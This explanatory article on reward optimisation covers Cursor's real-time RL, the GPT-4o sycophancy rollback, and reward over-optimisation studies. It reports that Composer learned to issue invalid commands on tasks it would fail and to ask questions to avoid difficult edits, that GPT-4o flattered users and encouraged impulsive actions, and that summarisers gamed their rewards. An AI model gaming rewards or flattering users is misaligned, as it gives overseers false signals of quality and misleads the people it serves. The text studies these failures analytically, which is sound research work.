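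They give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

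Training uses the ordinary policy gradient, which requires samples from the current model. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users and collects their responses before the next update, a cycle that takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This avoids the importance weights required to train on older logs, but few companies have enough traffic to do it.

Cursor reports that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, users who had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 25 and reject about 54 instead of 75.

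Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but a model can achieve this just by learning when not to make a suggestion. A separate filter might do the same. The Cursor team's post describes one in GitHub's competing product, Copilot, which reportedly hid suggestions with a score below 15%. The team preferred to change the model itself, but the post doesn't compare the two approaches.

Turning behaviour into a reward also involves guesswork. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar system for an open-source editor extension, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or does not press Tab within 10 seconds. A suggestion that the user read for 11 seconds and then accepted would therefore be recorded as rejected.

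### Edits that last and complaints that follow

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks in conversation with the user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs automatic tests to catch serious regressions.

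They argue that simulated programming tasks reproduce the computer well but the user badly, and that live interactions avoid this problem. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the company measured these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

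An A/B test is better evidence than a comparison of one month with the next, but the post gives no sample sizes or error margins and doesn't explain how Cursor identifies messages that express dissatisfaction. Complaints could have fallen because the shorter wait made users less irritable, rather than because the code improved. The published figures also don't separate the effect of the follow-up messages from that of the other rewards.

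The team found two faults in the rewards during training. First, they had originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it received no penalty for failing those tasks. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Second, the reward did not penalise the model for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A reward of zero for doing nothing was deliberate for Tab, but here it let the model avoid difficult work. The share of replies with edits fell sharply until the team changed the reward.

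Jackson and colleagues say that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, and that a model that scores higher must be better if the reward captures what users want. That condition is hard to meet because users may approve of something in the moment that does not serve them well, as happened with ChatGPT.

### Thumbs and flattery in ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, behaviour the AI field calls sycophancy. By 27 April the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt, and the next day it began restoring the old version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

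The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies.

A toy example shows how a change in weighting could do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest reply wins 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering one wins 0.72 to 0.68, even though the scores being combined are the same.

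OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. That reward plausibly contributed, but its effect is unmeasured.

How OpenAI missed the problem before release is better documented, though again only by OpenAI. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of them tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Its A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage, which are much the same reactions that the new reward had trained the model to get from users, so a larger test of the same kind would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked it.

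The problem at eBay was different because the ratings there were almost unrelated to quality. ChatGPT users were probably expressing a real preference, and their feedback was strong enough to change the model.

*GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

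In its first announcement, reproduced in part in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would be closer to what users need, but it is harder to learn from, because someone's satisfaction after a month depends on hundreds of replies and the training method would have to work out which of them were responsible.

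## What happens when the reward is optimised too far?

Reward over-optimisation occurs when training raises a reward while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. This probably happened in 2025, when ChatGPT began to flatter its users. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

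Random errors in human ratings average out over many updates, but a reward model's errors do not, because it gives the same output the same score every time. If it overrates summaries that end with a question, every such summary earns extra reward and training makes them more common. A reward model can therefore do harm even if it is accurate on average. Training can concentrate on the outputs whose scores are much too high, as the 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

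Some errors only exaggerate the improvement. Suppose the predicted reward $\hat{r}$ is the true reward $r$ plus an independent error $\varepsilon$, and both have normal distributions with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of an output with score $\hat{r}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \hat{r}] = \hat{r}\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r)}{\mathrm{Var}(r) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

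If the true reward and the reward model's error have equal variance, outputs that score 2 have an average true reward of 1. The other half of the score is error, but higher-scoring outputs are still better on average. Quality falls only if the errors break these assumptions, for instance by growing as outputs become less like the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on answers where longer was better, which then scores longer answers higher even when the extra words add nothing.

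### Higher ROUGE, worse summaries

The same thing can happen with a fixed metric. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained separate versions of a news summariser on reference summaries, on a ROUGE-L reward alone, and on a mixture of the two. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the summary and the reference, even if other words come between them. Five crowd workers rated each model's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

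| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the best ROUGE scores in this table and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One about a Formula 1 race ended with "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." and still had a ROUGE-1 score of 50, compared with 41.6 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. ROUGE gives credit for shared words even when the sentences around them make no sense. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, but those summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

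Adding supervised training fixed the readability problem but lost part of the ROUGE gain. People rated the mixed model slightly higher than the supervised one, by about 0.3 points on each scale, though the paper gives no margin of error.

This experiment compares finished models, so it doesn't show when the ROUGE reward became harmful. Stiennon and colleagues later studied this using best-of-n sampling, in which a model generates $n$ outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one, with $n$ up to 2,048. Summary quality peaked at a smaller $n$ when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model, and the peak was much lower.

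### From better summaries to gibberish

Learned rewards can be optimised further before quality falls, but training can still over-optimise them. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers with PPO against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With weaker penalties, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually the predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

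The paper includes eight summaries from a model that had reached a KL divergence of 250. Whatever the post was about, each summary contains three question marks in a row and the phrase "negatively effecting", and ends with a plea such as "pls halp". A post about a broken fridge becomes "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", followed by the usual phrases. The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. In a summary of 48 tokens, the limit for this task, a divergence of 250 means a typical token is about 180 times as probable under the trained model as under the original one.

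In another test, the researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of embarrassing stories whose writers were not asking for advice. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the added question higher about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the original higher about three quarters of the time. The policy that produced the gibberish was trained against a reward model of the smaller size. Reddit users often ask for advice, so the smaller model may have learned that a good summary ends with a request for help, which would explain the pleas.

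The experiment covers only one task and one reward model, but its evidence is unusually direct because people judged the outputs at each level of optimisation.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements to fit a precise curve would be very expensive. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each smaller model, and tracked the gold score.

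They measured distance from the original model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficient $a$ determines the initial gain, and $b$ determines how quickly further optimisation undoes it. For best-of-n sampling, the researchers calculated the KL divergence directly as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

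With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the formula for reinforcement learning gives:

| Distance $d$ | 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 20 | 64 | 149 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.35 | 0 |

The reward peaks near $d = 4.5$, and by $d = 12.2$ training has undone the entire gain. The best-of-n formula with the same coefficients peaks at 0.625 at $d = 1.25$ and returns to zero at $d = 2.5$. The coefficients in the real experiments differed between the two methods, so these toy curves don't show which method is better.

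For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, which makes it very sensitive to $b$. Reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to 10.3 and raises the reward there from 1.8 to 3.1. Predicting when to stop would therefore need a precise estimate of $b$. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. One caption in the paper wrongly gives the height as $a/2b$.

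#### How well do the formulas fit?

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results of a later experiment with $n$ up to 60,000. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker because they chose it after trying several alternatives on the data they already had. That formula also has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't describe the beginning of training.

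In reinforcement learning, larger reward models had a smaller $b$ but nearly the same $a$, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same comparisons did not help. The researchers tested only two sizes of language model, and the larger one gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

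Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from the original than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same predicted reward. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same with human judges.

Methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, also suffer from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning to results from these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

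#### What the simulated judge leaves out

The gold reward model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n sampling selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a long-winded description of a pothole, which scored 0.55 even though a person would surely have preferred the sponge.

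The gold model also had the same type of architecture as the models it trained, and may have shared some of their errors. An output that exploited a shared error would look like a real improvement. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human ones. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what they want. Labellers showed this gap in 2019 when they rewarded copied summaries. The shape of the curve agrees with Stiennon and colleagues' human results, but there is little reason to expect the same coefficients with human raters.

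### Limiting how far training goes

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation with a KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given distance from the original model it was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty raised the predicted reward at that distance, which made the results look better than they were. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

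A KL penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't correct the reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends both limiting how far the model moves and changing the reward itself. An improved reward can still fail under sufficiently strong optimisation.

#### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail to limit the damage if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rare too slowly as they get larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the original model.

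Suppose the original model produces a worthless output with a score of 10,000 once in 100 million samples. Raising that output's probability to 1%, while keeping the relative probabilities of all other outputs the same, adds 100 to the expected reward at a KL divergence of only about 0.13. If the worthless output scored a million and appeared once in a trillion samples, raising its probability to just 0.1% would add more reward, 1,000, at a smaller divergence, 0.02. With light-tailed errors, such scores would be far rarer. If the original probability of a score of 10,000 were $e^{-10{,}000}$, raising it to 1% would produce a divergence of about 100.

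Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, the best policies become arbitrarily useful as the penalty weakens. This result must depend on further assumptions, because bounded errors are light-tailed and can still do harm. In the earlier example, weakening the penalty made the overrated output C more likely.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so the catastrophic case is more a risk for future rewards than an explanation of past failures. Capping the reward is a simple precaution. With a cap of 10, the worthless output, produced 1% of the time, would add only 0.1 to the average reward. But a cap would not have prevented the pleas for help on Reddit if the reward model gave each of them a moderate bonus.

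### Asking several reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make each mistake harder to exploit. Suppose five models score a bad summary at 2.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The median is 0.1, so the summary gains little from the one model that overrates it. But if all five give it 2.0 because it is long, no way of combining the scores will help.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the sequence-to-sequence model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed between copies of the same size. They then turned each copy into five reward models for each task. Reward models of the same size for the same task were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two from different copies disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

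Reward models trained on comparisons have no common zero point, so the researchers added a small penalty that kept the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

Ensembles of reward models built from different T5 copies worked best. With the largest reward models, Reddit summaries selected by such an ensemble beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built from a single copy and 85.3% for a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, over-optimisation was most common with single reward models and least common with ensembles built from different copies.

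However, the reward models in these ensembles still had some biases in common:

- Training for helpful dialogue raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
- Training for better Reddit summaries doubled their length and the amount of text copied from the post.
- Training for factual news summaries made them shorter, with fewer numbers.

All the reward models in an ensemble rewarded these changes, so checking for disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to underestimate their uncertainty about outputs far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

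The evaluation had a similar weakness because its main judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences. A second judge, a PaLM 2 language model that was not trained on them, detected more over-optimisation. No people judged the outputs, so the win rates may still overstate the benefit.

### Correcting the reward during training

#### Length corrections

Many reward models overrate long outputs, so one remedy is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. For DPO-style methods, the 2024 scaling study found that a length correction changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The model can instead exploit other flaws that the correction doesn't fix.

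#### Fresh labels

New labels can correct errors that nobody anticipated, because people judge the outputs the model is producing now. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the final true reward is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

In the toy example, splitting the training up to $d = 4.5$ into four rounds would raise the final reward from 1.8 to 4.3. This is only a calculation, and it assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each round. The formula also can't hold for large $k$, since it predicts that the reward grows without limit as rounds are added.

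The 2019 summarisation experiments provide some direct evidence that regular retraining helps, but more labels did not correct the labellers' own preference for copying.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model during PPO, correcting for the change in the language model's outputs. It also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's model instead of the original one, so the model can move further from the original. Ordinary PPO improved with a well-tuned KL penalty but still performed worse than this method. The method worked better with longer intervals between retraining. However, most of the experiments used a gold reward model in place of people.

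### Predicting the limit

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple rule for how the best KL divergence depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average improvement from $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then be no larger than

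$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Choosing the best of $N$ random responses gains roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$. A divergence of $K$ allows about as much selection as choosing among $e^K$ responses, and $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$ responses. The smaller of the two limits determines the possible gain.

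If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons limit the gain to about $3.3\sigma$, and a KL divergence above 5.3 cannot raise that limit. Ten million comparisons would raise it only to $4.9\sigma$, so a thousand times as much data increases the maximum gain by about half.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward models, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The pattern held when they randomised the labels so that about a third changed. For the smallest reward models, though, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well ($R^2 = 0.990$).

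The rule justifies only a slightly larger KL divergence when developers have more data. It bounds the possible gain but doesn't predict how much quality will fall if training goes past the best point. The experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a mathematical reweighting of sampled responses. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and real policy training to future work.

### Detecting over-optimisation

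Developers could also watch for signs that training has gone too far. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for stopping training runs on a shared computing platform:

- Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs that were exploiting their reward. It also stopped 24.7% of healthy runs, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in both.
- Stopping every run at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut short 64.5% of healthy runs.
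- EvalStop's own rule monitors separate evaluation scores. Of the runs it stopped, 98.3% were exploiting their reward, and it stopped only 1.5% of healthy ones.

The third rule depends on evaluations that do not share the reward's flaws. A rule based on OpenAI's 2025 A/B tests would probably have let the flattering model continue.

A model's internal activity may provide another signal of over-optimisation. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a run that collapsed after the language model learned to exploit its reward model's tendency to overrate apologies. The paper reports that the language model's hidden states (the vectors it computes while processing text) differed clearly between over-optimised and normal responses. The comparison uses only eight responses of each type, too few to estimate how often a detector based on hidden states would raise a false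 alarm. The method also gives the reward model feedback from the language model during training, so that the reward model relies less on superficial patterns.

### Learned metrics as translation rewards

Translation developers now use learned metrics such as MetricX-24 as rewards. Like any reward model, these metrics have errors that training can exploit. In the 2018 eBay experiment, an early case of this, the reward model's estimates rose while the translations got worse.

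Reporting a second metric gives some protection, but metrics trained on the same WMT judgements may share errors. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the judge trained on the same preferences as the rewards missed some of the over-optimisation. Combining metrics in the reward has the same limitation as an ensemble. BLEU and a learned metric probably share fewer errors than two learned metrics do, which supports adding BLEU in the Japanese–English CAT-Translate models.

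Human evaluation is a safer check if people judge translations that the system produces after training. It is not enough that a metric agreed with people on earlier systems, because that agreement can disappear after training, as it did for ROUGE on summaries.
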